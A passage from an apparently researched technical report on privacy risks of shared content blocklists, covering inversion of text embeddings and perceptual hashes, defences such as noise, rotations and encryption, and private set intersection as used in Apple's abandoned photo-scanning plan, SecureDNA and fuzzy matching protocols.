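Embeddings are much larger than perceptual hashes. The embeddings that Elaasar and Lopes attacked contain 768, 1,024 or 1,536 numbers, depending on the encoder. If each number takes up 32 bits, which is common, the largest is 49,152 bits long, 192 times the length of a PDQ hash and about 43 times that of a PhotoDNA hash.

The difference is even greater when each fingerprint's length is compared with that of its content. A perceptual hash is far too short to contain its picture. But a 70-character prompt takes up 560 bits as plain text, and its embedding can be almost 90 times as long, so an embedding has ample room for every word of a short text.

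Limited capacity doesn't explain why recovery gets so much harder by 81 tokens. Even a 1,000-word text, at about six characters per word including spaces, takes up roughly 48,000 bits, which would just about fit into the largest of these embeddings. But encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings near each other, which doesn't require preserving the exact wording. They seem to preserve much of it anyway when the text is short.

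Text also gives an attacker a clearer endpoint than an image does, because each word is either right or wrong. A rebuilt image may never match the original exactly, since every patch can be slightly too light or too dark. But if vec2text gets close enough to choose the correct word at every position, it recovers the original text exactly.

An attacker might therefore recover a blurred likeness from a stolen PDQ hash, with much of it drawn from the training pictures. They might recover the whole of a short prompt from its embedding, including the name of the person it was about.

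Apple's NeuralHash falls between the two, because Apple's software derives the hash from an embedding of 128 numbers. At 32 bits per number, that embedding would be 4,096 bits, about 43 times the size of the 96-bit hash. Sharing the full embedding would therefore reveal everything the hash does and probably much more.

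## Protecting embeddings with noise, compression or secret keys

The operator of a shared list could alter each embedding before sending it out, hoping it would still match similar texts but no longer reveal the text it was made from. *TextCrafter* (2025), which proposes one such method, describes these goals as conflicting. The altered embedding has to give an attacker worse reconstructions, yet stay close to the original and work as well as before. On a blocklist, working well means avoiding missed matches, which let banned texts through, and false matches, which block harmless ones.

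Researchers have mostly tested these defences first against attacks that make no allowance for them. Tests with better-prepared attackers have usually given worse results.

### How noise affects a match

The simplest defence is to add a small random amount to each number in the embedding, as Morris and colleagues suggested when they published vec2text. They drew these amounts from a bell curve (Gaussian noise), whose standard deviation gives the typical size of the change.

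*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) works through the usual example of adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of an embedding's 768 numbers. The changes combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, so the noise moves the embedding by about √768 × 0.01, or 0.28. If the embedding has length 1, this is more than a quarter of its length.

The match score changes much less, because the noise points in a random direction and nearly all of it is at right angles to whatever the platform compares with the entry. For embeddings of length 1, the typical error in the score is

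displacement ÷ √(number of dimensions).

Here that is 0.28 ÷ 27.7, or 0.01. A text that would have scored 0.90 will score between 0.88 and 0.92 about 95% of the time. The noise also slightly lengthens the listed embedding, which lowers every cosine similarity by about 4%, but the operator can compensate by lowering the minimum score.

Seputis and Langerak tested several noise levels on five collections of text. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave the best compromise, making vec2text's reconstructions much poorer while barely changing search results.

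Ten times as much noise would cause errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose a list has 10,000 entries, a match requires a score of at least 0.85, and a harmless text would score 0.55 with every entry if there were no noise. A false match would then require an error of at least 0.3, or three standard deviations. This happens about once in 740 comparisons, so the text would match about 13 entries by accident. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would match none.

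### Removing the noise first

Noise disrupts the corrections vec2text makes to its guesses. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can obtain only noisy embeddings, even for their own guesses. Each correction then compares the embeddings of the guess and the target, and their separate noise adds a displacement of about 0.39 unrelated to the text. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks until noise makes up most of the measured difference.

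The DAEI attack first uses a neural network to estimate the clean embedding. The network can be trained without clean embeddings because a known statistical result estimates its average error from noisy data alone, provided the noise is Gaussian. DAEI cleans both the target and the embedding of each guess before vec2text compares them.

The table shows BLEU scores, which rise as more runs of words match the original and reach 100 for identical texts. The middle column shows scores for a version of vec2text that the researchers retrained on noisy embeddings.

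| Texts | No noise | Noise, retrained vec2text | Noise, DAEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training texts, GTR-base encoder | 62.5 | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| Similar to training texts, GTE-base encoder | 43.9 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| Toxic prompts | 81.1 | 21.3 | 72.2 |
| Python code | 67.3 | 19.3 | 50.8 |
| Medical exam questions | 66.9 | 17.4 | 48.7 |
| Climate claims | 53.5 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| News | 10.2 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

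For GTR-base, DAEI raised the score by 154%, to 78% of the score without noise. On a simpler measure of shared words, it scored 77 out of 100, compared with 87 without noise. An attacker would therefore recover most of the words in a typical short text, and many of its phrases. Wang and colleagues don't report how many texts DAEI recovered exactly, or how often it recovered names and numbers.

The noise never hid the texts completely. Even the retrained vec2text scored 58 on shared words, although some of these were probably common words that any English text would contain.

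Of these texts, the toxic prompts most resemble what AI developers might put on a shared list, and DAEI recovered them best. It recovered the news texts poorly even without noise. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the news texts were about twice as long as the others.

DAEI removed only part of the noise. For GTR-base, the cleaning network reduced the squared error by 29%. It raised the BLEU score to 36 when used alone with vec2text and to 49 when trained together with the text generator.

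Varying the amount of noise would not help much either. Wang and colleagues trained DAEI on noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and it still scored 40 when the standard deviation was 0.02. The attacker needs to know roughly how much noise to expect, but can estimate the standard deviation to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times.

A dishonest member who ran the encoder himself would probably have an easier task than this attacker, because only the listed entries would be noisy.

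### Noise with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy is a guarantee that a randomised result would have been almost as likely if the input had been different, so anyone who sees the result learns little about the input. A number called epsilon limits how much the probabilities may differ, and a smaller epsilon requires more noise.

For embeddings, researchers use a version whose limit depends on distance. It makes similar texts hard to tell apart but does less to hide the differences between very different texts.

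Kim and colleagues tested this defence against Zero2Text, the attack that learns about the encoder while running. They used medical texts and an OpenAI encoder that produces 1,536 numbers. The last column scores, out of 100, how well the recovered words matched the original in order. The two middle columns follow from the noise level, assuming embeddings of length 1.

| Epsilon ÷ dimensions | Average displacement | Typical error in match score | Zero2Text's score |
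|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.026 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 19.3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.10 | 13.8 |

With noise that would suit a blocklist, at a typical match error of 0.026, the Zero2Text attack kept about 90% of its original score.

The strongest noise nearly halved the score. Kim and colleagues still call the attack robust because an older attack, ALGEN, did only about as well on unprotected embeddings. This comparison makes the attack look stronger than it was. Zero2Text scored 9.7 in a separate test with plain random noise, probably in large part from words common in any such text, so perhaps only about 4 of the 13.8 points came from the embedding. But the strongest noise would cause as many false matches as in the harmless-text example, and Kim and colleagues did not measure its effect on search or matching.

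The formal guarantee is very weak at these settings. Even with the strongest noise, epsilon is 0.25 × 1,536, or 384. For two embeddings only 0.1 apart (a similarity of 0.995), the guarantee allows a result to be more than 10^16 times as likely for one text as for the other. So the protection has to be judged from experiments, as with ordinary noise.

### Storing less of the embedding

Another approach is to store each number less precisely. Seputis and Langerak rounded embeddings to 8 bits per number. Search quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by no more than 0.005 in any of their five collections. The BLEU scores of vec2text's reconstructions fell from 36–63 to 16–27. The smallest drop, from 36 to 27, was for questions from Quora, which are about as short as many chatbot prompts.

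These drops are surprisingly large, given how little rounding changes an embedding. Even if the largest of its 768 numbers were 1, rounding would typically move the embedding by only about 0.06, and real embeddings have smaller numbers. The drops probably come more from the published vec2text networks' sensitivity to small changes than from information lost in rounding. A rounded embedding still takes up 6,144 bits, about 11 times as many as a 70-character prompt. Seputis and Langerak warn that an attacker could train on rounded embeddings, but they did not test this.

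Microsoft's *BinaryShield* showed that coarser embeddings can still be useful for matching paraphrased attacks. This doesn't show that they are hard to invert, since a fingerprint that matches well can still be invertible.

The operator could also store fewer numbers per embedding. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) found that 90% of the variation in one encoder's 1,024-number embeddings lay in 291 directions, so many of the other directions may matter little for matching. Removing them might also hide some useful details, such as names and quantities, but this is speculation. Elaasar and Lopes did not test shortened embeddings.

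### Pooling several vectors into one

Pooling replaces several vectors with their average. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses it to let people question a chatbot without sending it their text. The user's device computes one vector for each token, averages them in groups of four, adds noise and sends the result to a language model trained to read such vectors.

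Yoon and colleagues attacked these vectors with a method based on ZSinvert, which needs no training on the target encoder. ZSinvert was designed for single embeddings, so they also tried averaging all of a text's noisy vectors into one. The reconstructions then scored below 6 out of 100 (reported as below 0.06) on ROUGE-L, the word-order measure that Kim and colleagues also used.

An attacker who had trained on the noisy vectors did much better. On another set of medical questions, this attacker scored 44 with groups of four tokens, 34 with groups of eight and 18 with groups of sixteen.

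Some of that success came from guessing the format. The texts were invented patient descriptions with a fixed structure, and in the published examples the attacker reproduced the standard phrases but got ages and illnesses wrong. Yoon and colleagues counted recovered details only for a weaker attacker, who found about 10% of the symptoms and 1% of the ages and earlier conditions. It is unclear how much private information the stronger attacker recovered.

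Pooling alone is unlikely to explain the protection, because ordinary text encoders already reduce a whole passage to one vector, and vec2text can still recover text from that vector. Yoon and colleagues also found that adding noise made reconstruction harder at every group size.

They did not test whether the vectors could be used for matching, which seems doubtful because the noise is so strong. If each 1,024-number vector starts with a length of 1, as their privacy calculation assumes, the noise moves it by nearly 14 times that length. The typical error in a match score would be about 0.43 for one vector, and still about 0.11 after averaging the scores of 16 vectors. Grouping also causes a problem, because an extra word at the start of a text moves the later words into different groups, which changes the vectors.

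A language model can learn to compensate for some of this damage, but it still loses accuracy. The larger of the two models tested averaged 93% accuracy on medical and legal questions without noise and 73% with it. Larger groups reduced accuracy further, from 90% with groups of four to 76% with groups of sixteen on the legal questions.

### Secret rotations

A secret rotation turns every embedding around the origin in the same way. A quarter turn changes the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their similarity stays at 0.96. If the platform applies the same rotation to the embeddings of its uploads and those on the list, it finds the same matches as before.

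An outsider who stole the rotated list would have trouble using it. Even if he guessed the right text and embedded it with the public encoder, he would be comparing (3, 4) with (−4, 3), and the similarity would be 0. With hundreds of dimensions, there are far too many rotations to try. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses secret rotations to hide text from a server that runs a language model. It claims only that the rotations prevent this kind of direct comparison, and offers no formal cryptographic guarantee.

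The rotation stays secret only while attackers have no examples of the same embeddings before and after it. Nouyep and colleagues tested three published methods that transform embeddings with a secret key, some of which also add noise. All three largely preserved search results. But an attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least eight of the top ten search results.

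Larger embeddings gave little extra protection, probably because most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. Noise limited how accurately the attacker could recover the originals, but the attack did not need many more pairs. Combining two of the methods did not help much either.

Nouyep and colleagues did not try to turn the recovered embeddings back into text. They also assumed that the company hosting the database helped the attacker obtain the pairs. An outsider would find these pairs hard to get, because he would have to know hundreds of entries and which transformed embedding belonged to each. Members who can transform any text they like could produce the pairs themselves.

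Using several keys can also reveal how a list is organised. When Nouyep and colleagues gave each of nine groups of documents its own key, a standard clustering program sorted the transformed embeddings into the right groups almost perfectly, without any keys or pairs. If a list used a different key for each type of banned content, a thief could probably tell which entries were of the same type.

A complicated transformation cannot replace a secret key. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) tested a learned transformation that used no key and altered a prompt's embeddings before sending them to a language model. An attacker who could choose inputs and observe how the transformation changed them recovered every content word or word part, even though the transformation seemed to hide the words from a simple lookup. This worked in all 42 tests in which the attacker had studied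 one trained version of the transformation and the victim used another.

### Encryption that preserves distances

Some encryption schemes roughly preserve the distances between vectors so that a server can search them without the key. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CAPRISE, designed for people who store private files with a cloud company. It multiplies each embedding by a secret number and adds noise generated from a secret key. With this encryption, the BLEU score of vec2text's reconstructions fell from 83 to 12. Encrypting 128 embeddings added 15 milliseconds to the 80 it took to compute them.

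The protection is probably weaker than this drop suggests. Ye and colleagues tested only ordinary vec2text, which is designed for embeddings at their normal scale. They multiplied each embedding by a secret number, 3, which leaves its direction unchanged. Relative to an original length of 1, the noise moved the embedding by at most 0.075, about a quarter as far as in the Gaussian example. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a similar defence that relies on a secret scaling factor. It argues that defences which modify embeddings directly have limited effect because the embeddings remain closely tied to the meaning of the text.

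CAPRISE also gives a weaker guarantee about matches than an exact rotation does. With the tested settings, it guarantees the correct order of two entries only if their distances from the query differ by more than 0.2. Entries with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 are at distances of about 0.45 and 0.63, which differ by only about 0.18, so their order isn't guaranteed, although it would usually be preserved.

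Ye and colleagues add further noise to each query to hide what the user is looking for, which makes searches less efficient. With 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each, the user had to retrieve between 58 and 258 candidates to be sure of including the five closest.

### Why members need the key

CAPRISE suits a single owner of private files because the owner keeps the key and the cloud company never needs it. With a shared blocklist, every company that checked its own uploads would need the key, as with keyed exact hashes. That key also decrypts the stored embeddings, so each company could decrypt the whole list. Rotations have the same problem, since anyone who can rotate an upload can also rotate an entry back.

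A dishonest member can do more damage with a transformed embedding than with an exact hash, which only lets them test guesses. They can recover the original embedding, or something close to it, and then try to reconstruct a text that nobody had guessed.

Secret rotations are still worthwhile against outsiders, because they barely reduce matching accuracy and make a stolen list much harder to use. Noise is the main defence that could also work against members, as long as the operator adds it before sharing the list and keeps any clean copy out of their reach. But the published tests don't identify an amount of noise that hides short texts from a well-prepared attacker and keeps matches accurate. DAEI still recovered most words at a noise level that would change match scores by only about 0.02. Zero2Text kept three-quarters of its score at a noise level that would typically change match scores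 by 0.05, which is enough to cause mistakes on a list where harmless and banned texts score similarly.

A list whose banned texts are very different from ordinary ones could tolerate more noise. Testing whether that would be enough would require measuring false and missed matches on a realistic blocklist and attacking the same embeddings with a method trained against the defence, and none of these studies did both.

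## Comparing lists without revealing them

A secret key does not stop members from testing guesses, because members need the key to check their own uploads. Private set intersection (PSI) avoids this problem by letting two parties compare their private lists without either one getting the other's list in a form it can search. Each party learns which items the lists share and usually how long the other's list is, but nothing else about the other's entries.

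### A comparison with small numbers

Suppose companies A and B want to know which flagged items they have in common. They agree on a public hash function that turns any item into a number from 1 to 100. A's three items become 5, 12 and 20, and B's become 7, 12 and 30. If they exchanged these numbers, each could guess at the other's items, as the German leaker did with domain names.

Instead, each company picks a secret exponent. A picks 3 and B picks 7. To scramble an item, a company raises the item's number to its exponent, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder. A cubes 12 to get 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 11. The companies then exchange their scrambled numbers, and each scrambles the other's numbers again with its own exponent.

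| Owner | Item | After the owner's exponent | After the other company's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| A | 12 | 11 | **29** |
| A | 20 | 21 | 82 |
| B | 7 | 90 | 83 |
| B | 12 | 38 | **29** |
| B | 30 | 47 | 96 |

Only 29 appears on both sides of the final comparison. An item on both lists always ends up as the same number because the exponents can be applied in either order, so (12³)⁷ and (12⁷)³ both equal 12²¹. Different items end up as different numbers.

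If B returns A's numbers in the order they arrived, A can see that its second item is the match. If B shuffles them first, A learns only that there is one match. The companies can also arrange for only one of them to see the final numbers.

To find out whether B's list contains item 30, A would have to calculate 30⁷, but it doesn't know the secret exponent, 7. With numbers this small, A could try every exponent. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, with about 10^77 possible exponents, and nobody has a practical way to find the right one. Their security depends on the Decision Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is roughly that nobody can tell items scrambled with the same secret exponent from random points. The assumption appears to hold for today's computers, though not for a large quantum computer.

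### Making every guess a request

In the example, both companies bring a finished list, but a platform has to check a constant stream of uploads against one list. It can do this with an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), a protocol in which one party applies its secret key to another party's input without seeing the input or revealing the key.

The same small numbers show how it works. Suppose B now runs a keyserver whose secret key is 7, and members have a list of items hashed with that key. Item 12 is on the list as 38. Company A wants to check an upload that the public hash turns into 12:

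1. A raises 12 to a random exponent, say 3, and sends the keyserver the result, 11.
2. The keyserver raises 11 to the power of 7 and returns 29.
3. A undoes its own exponent. For these numbers, raising 29 to the 67th power reverses the cubing and gives 38.
4. A looks for 38 on the list and finds it.

The keyserver saw only the number 11. It can't learn anything about the upload from that number, because A chooses a new random exponent each time. A has learned the keyed hash of one item, but it can't work out the key or hash another item without the keyserver's help.

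This prevents offline guessing, because even a member with the whole list can't test a guess without querying the keyserver, which can count requests and refuse them above a limit. The member also can't use the attacks that rebuild pictures from perceptual hashes or text from embeddings, because those attacks need the fingerprint itself and the entries on this list look like random numbers.

A request limit gives less protection when honest members need to make more requests. Under a limit of a million requests a day, trying 400 million domain names would take more than a year. But a platform with a billion uploads a day needs a limit above a billion. A dishonest employee who spread 400 million guesses over 100 days would increase that platform's requests by only 0.4%. The keyserver couldn't identify the guesses by their content either, because it can't read the requests.

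### Apple's plan for photographs on phones

Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to check iCloud photos for known abuse images used a more elaborate form of PSI. The company wanted to find matches among the photos people uploaded, learn nothing about their other photos, and avoid putting a readable list on more than a billion devices.

The list would have come from child-safety organisations. Apple (2021) said in a security review that it would keep only hashes supplied independently by at least two organisations working under different governments. Apple would then scramble each hash with the same secret number, store the results in a table, fill the empty slots with random points, and build the table into the operating system. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, prove that under the Diffie-Hellman assumption a phone's owner could learn from this table only the size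 of the list.

When someone uploaded a photograph, the phone would compute its NeuralHash and look in the two slots where a matching entry could be. It would mix the contents of those slots with random numbers to make encryption keys. It would then use these keys to encrypt a voucher, a small file that went to Apple along with the photograph. If the photograph was on the list, Apple could use its secret number to recompute one of the keys and decrypt the voucher. Otherwise, the keys would be random to Apple, and it couldn't decrypt the voucher. The phone couldn't detect whether the photograph had matched.

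Opening a voucher would not yet show Apple the photograph, because the low-resolution copy inside had a second layer of encryption and only the phone had the key. The voucher also contained one share of that key, made with a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

The simplest version of this method uses a straight line. The key is the height where the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the line. A single point gives no information about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. A curve that bends more takes more points to determine, so a higher threshold requires such a curve. Apple planned to begin with a threshold of 30 matching photographs.

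Apple could still have counted the vouchers that opened. To make the count unreliable, phones would sometimes send a fake voucher that opened like a real match but contained a useless share. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) gives the example of an account with 25 real matches and 70 fakes. Apple would see 95 vouchers open, but it couldn't recover the key or tell how many were real.

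Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could separate the real shares from the fakes and decrypt the low-resolution copies of the matching photographs. An employee would look at these copies before Apple closed the account and reported it to NCMEC.

The phone would never receive the result of the comparison. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that a user who could see the result could add test pictures and watch whether the number of matches changed. Apple could keep the result from the phone because Apple would be the one acting on it, but a company that checks its own uploads has to learn which ones match.

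The data volumes would have been manageable. A compressed point on Apple's chosen curve takes 33 bytes. Decentralized Thoughts describes an improved table that needs about a quarter more slots than entries, so a million entries would take about 41 megabytes on each phone. All 12.1 million hashes on NCMEC's current list would take about 500 megabytes. The method for sorting real shares from fakes would add only about 570 bytes to each voucher if it allowed for 70 fakes.

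### Why Apple dropped it

The threshold partly protected against false matches. In Apple's test, 3 of 100 million harmless photographs matched the list. To be safe, the company assumed a rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that gave an account less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flagged by mistake.

This calculation doesn't cover deliberately created false matches. *Bugs in our Pockets*, an analysis by security researchers, reports that people recovered NeuralHash from Apple's software in August 2021, the month of the announcement. Researchers then published tools for making pictures with a chosen hash. To catch such cases, Apple's design included a second perceptual hash on its servers in addition to the human review.

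Critics largely accepted the cryptography. They mainly objected that people had to trust whoever controlled the list. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* summarises the concern that a government might pressure Apple or NCMEC to add hashes of other material, or that an intruder might add them. Phone owners wouldn't notice, because the list was scrambled to keep it secret.

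Apple had paused the plan after the criticism, and the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, says it ended in December 2022. In a letter to the group, Apple (2023) wrote that it had found no practical way to carry out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy. It argued that scanning everyone's stored photographs would give data thieves new openings, and that a tool built to find one kind of content could later be used to search for political or religious material. In its 2021 review, Apple had presented safeguards against misuse of the list. In the letter, it did not identify a flaw in the protocol or discuss why those safeguards were insufficient.

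US law did not require Apple to replace the plan. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit brought by two people over child sexual abuse material on iCloud. She said that no existing law requires companies to search for this material proactively, and that any change would have to come from lawmakers.

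### SecureDNA and its secret list

SecureDNA, which a Swiss foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, uses an OPRF to protect a sensitive list. Companies that make DNA to order can use SecureDNA to check whether an order contains material from a known biological hazard. Customers may regard their orders as trade secrets, and the list has to stay secret because it could help someone evade the check.

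*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes SecureDNA, which compares short pieces of DNA. The pieces are short enough to guess, so neither plain hashes nor a shared key would be safe. SecureDNA instead leaves the key with separate keyservers.

To add an entry, a curator has the keyservers hash it with the blinding method from the small-number example. The curator then gives the finished hash to a database server, which never receives the entry.

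When an order arrives, the DNA maker's software divides it into pieces, blinds each piece with a random exponent and sends the blinded pieces to the keyservers. The keyservers apply the key and send them back. The software removes the blinding and sends the finished hashes to the database server, which reports any matches. The database server also returns a signed and dated receipt, so the DNA maker can later prove that it checked the order against a particular version of the list.

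| Party | What it can learn | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyservers | how many pieces a DNA maker submits | the orders, the finished hashes and the list |
| Database server | which hashes match, and whether the same hash turns up in several orders | the DNA behind the hashes |
| DNA maker | which pieces of its own orders match | the rest of the list |

Anyone with the key could work out both the list and the orders by guessing, so SecureDNA uses Shamir's method to split the key among several keyservers. Baum and colleagues give an example with five keyservers, any three of which can answer a request. Each of the three applies its own share to the blinded piece, and the DNA maker's software combines their replies into the result that the full key would have given, without reassembling the key. A thief who broke into two servers would learn nothing about the key, and the servers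 regularly replace their shares so that he can't collect enough of them over several years.

The basic guarantees assume that every party follows the protocol, though it may try to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Baum and colleagues describe additional proofs and duplicate databases that would protect against cheating servers. Three of the five keyservers could still expose everything if they worked together.

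The keyservers limit each DNA maker to the number of requests it could plausibly need. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in how the servers identified whoever was contacting them. An attacker could have used it to get round these limits and make more guesses, though the researchers did not break the cryptography. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the weakness.

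The published figures suggest that exact matching would be affordable for a large platform. SecureDNA's keyservers, modest four-core machines, processed 4,400 letters of DNA a second. The DNA maker's software processed about 1,100 a second on each processor core. The prototype could check 10 billion letters a year for about $8,000.

An uploaded picture requires only one keyed hash, while a long order requires at least one per letter. A platform with a billion uploads a day would send about 11,600 requests a second on average. Each keyserver would therefore need about three of these machines, plus spare capacity for busy hours. At 32 bytes per request, the platform would send about 32 gigabytes a day to each keyserver it used and receive about the same amount back.

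### A proposal for Take It Down

Hawkes and her colleagues proposed PSI for NCMEC's Take It Down service, which now sends participating platforms the hash of every reported picture. Under the proposal, a platform would learn only the hashes of reported pictures that it already stores, so it would gain little new information.

One list would be tiny compared with the other. People submitted about 273,000 images and videos to Take It Down in 2025, while a platform such as Instagram stores billions. In an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange, both lists travel between the parties. At 33 bytes per item, the reports would take up about 9 megabytes and a billion stored pictures would take up 33 gigabytes. The platform's list would also have to be sent in both directions.

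Hawkes and colleagues hoped to reduce this burden by combining two kinds of protocol. Unbalanced protocols are designed for one small list and one very large one. Outsourced protocols give some of the work to an independent helper, which could be NCMEC because it already runs the service. The team knew of no protocol that did both, and planned to design, build and test one.

A limited search of research preprints found no sign that anyone has implemented the proposal since. Under it, platforms would also miss many of the edited copies they now catch by allowing some bits to differ, because ordinary PSI finds only identical hashes. Protocols for near matches exist but have been slow. In early tests of Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocol, each query against about a million hashes took 27.5 seconds, not counting network delays, according to *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity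 Testing* (2021).

### Guesses entered as real items

A PSI protocol doesn't check where the items on a list come from. If two AI labs use one to compare the prompts they have flagged, one lab could add a million guessed prompts to its list, and each match on a guess would confirm that the other lab had flagged that prompt. The other lab would notice only that the list was long.

The guesser would learn less than he could from a stolen list of perceptual hashes or embeddings. A failed guess doesn't show how close it was, so he can't improve it step by step. He also gets only as many attempts as the other side allows, though he may not need many to guess names, slogans and widely circulated prompts.

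Only the party that receives the answer can use it to test guesses. Apple's plan gave the answer only to Apple. The design in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) gives it only to the user's device, which keeps the operator from learning what the user has but lets the user test items against the list. When companies share a list, each member needs answers about its own content and can therefore misuse them.

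### Checking a list that nobody can read

Protocols that hide a list's entries also hide its mistakes. The public learned that Germany's blocklist covered all the sales listings on Discogs only because somebody decoded the list. If the routers had used an OPRF with strict limits, the error might have gone unnoticed unless a user ran into it.

The operator could also add entries deliberately. Apple's table had spare slots that were supposed to contain random points, and Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could put extra entries there instead. A table with 1.25 million slots for a million approved entries would have room for up to 250,000 unapproved ones.

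Decentralized Thoughts suggests a cryptographic remedy. An outside body such as NCMEC would certify the approved hashes, and Apple would publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof would show that the table contained the certified hashes and that the remaining slots contained no entries. Apple preferred measures outside the protocol. It planned to give every phone the same table, publish a checksum that users could compare with their own phone's, and let auditors confirm at Apple's premises that it had built the table correctly.

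*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), by Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, develops the idea of public checks further. Hawkes and colleagues cite it as an answer to some concerns about scanning on phones. Its protocols are meant to let outsiders verify that independent groups have approved the list, let the operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and ensure that users eventually learn of false matches.

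Proving that a picture is not on the list helps people who fear that a government has added, for instance, a protest poster. It also gives people another way to guess what is listed, because an operator who can't provide the proof reveals that the picture is probably on the list. The operator would have to restrict who can request proofs and for which pictures.

These checks can show that the right organisations approved an entry, but not whether it belongs on the list. Apple's rule that two independent bodies must supply the same hash offers some protection against error and political pressure. It suits well-known abuse images, which several hotlines are likely to have seen. If AI laboratories adopted the same rule, they would have to leave out any flagged output that only one of them had seen, which would probably exclude most of them.

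## Private matching of near-copies

The exchange with secret exponents finds only identical items, so it would miss edited pictures and reworded chatbot answers. In the average-hash example, pasting a logo onto the photograph changed 2 of the hash's 16 bits. Scrambling the original and changed hashes with secret exponents would make them look unrelated.

The operator could try listing every hash close enough to count as a match. With the 16-bit hash and a threshold of 3, each picture would need 697 entries, which is manageable. With a 256-bit PDQ hash and a threshold of 30, it would need about 10^39 entries. The two sides instead have to compute the distance between their fingerprints without showing them to each other, often separately for every pair, which takes far more work than looking up an exact match.

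### Measuring distance under encryption

Cryptographers call this task fuzzy private set intersection. Blass and Noubir, in *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption*, begin with some simple arithmetic. They replace every 0 in both hashes with −1, multiply the hashes position by position and add up the results. A position where the bits agree contributes 1, and a position where they differ contributes −1. This gives

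Hamming distance = (number of bits − sum) ÷ 2.

For the photograph with the logo, 14 bits agree and 2 differ, so the sum is 12 and the distance is (16 − 12) ÷ 2, or 2.

The sender encrypts each of its hashes so that a key made from another hash can decrypt it only if the two hashes are a specific distance apart. For each of its own hashes, the receiver gets one key for every distance that counts as a match, through an exchange that reveals nothing about its hashes to the sender. The receiver then tries every key on every encrypted hash and learns which pairs match, how far apart they are, and the unencrypted form of the sender's matching hashes.

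That last item is a drawback for a blocklist, where the operator would be the sender. A member whose upload matched exactly would learn nothing new from the listed hash, but a member with a near match would receive the hash of content it might never have held and could try to rebuild that content from it.

The protocol used 128 megabytes of network traffic to compare two lists of 1,024 hashes, while an earlier protocol by Chakraborti and colleagues would need an estimated 212 gigabytes. Computation is the bottleneck, because the two lists form about a million pairs, which took one processor about 90 minutes to test.

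Those hashes had only 16 bits, and any distance below 8 counted as a match. About 40% of random pairs would pass that test, so the experiment measured running time for a matching rule too loose to be useful. The running time grew in proportion to both the length of the hash and the threshold. If that continued up to PDQ's length and recommended threshold, checking one upload against a million entries would take the same processor nearly four days. Splitting the pairs among more processors would shorten this. A machine with 192 threads cut one of the researchers' longer runs from six hours to 26 minutes.

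Other protocols save work by assuming that the items on a list are conveniently spread out. According to Blass and Noubir, a protocol by Gao and colleagues needs each of the receiver's items to have a unique value in more positions than the threshold. If each position holds a single bit, at most one item in a list of three or more can have a unique value in any given position. With 256 positions and 31 needed per item, the receiver's list could hold at most eight PDQ hashes.

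A protocol by Chongchitmate and colleagues assumes that any two items are either within the matching threshold or at least three times that distance apart. With a PDQ threshold of 30 bits, no two fingerprints could then differ by between 30 and 90 bits. Unrelated pictures usually meet this condition, since they differ in about 128 bits, but copies with a large logo or a crop may not. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) also assumes that the items are spread in a certain way and that both sides follow the protocol. Blass and Noubir warn that such protocols can leak information or fail silently when real data break their assumptions.

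Another approach replaces one test of closeness with several tests of equality. *Reliable Homomorphic Matching for Fuzzy Labeled PSI at Scale* (Uzun, 2026) describes protocols in which the receiver learns only the labels of listed records similar to its query. A label might be the type of banned content. An earlier protocol of this kind compares samples of the bits.

Suppose such a protocol compared ten random samples of 16 bits from each PDQ hash and required at least two to agree completely. A copy with 10 changed bits would match about 99% of the time, and an unrelated picture would almost never match. But a copy with 30 changed bits, at the recommended threshold, would match only about 37% of the time. Sampling therefore can't apply the threshold exactly, and the operator has to accept some errors on either side of it.

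### Searching only part of the list

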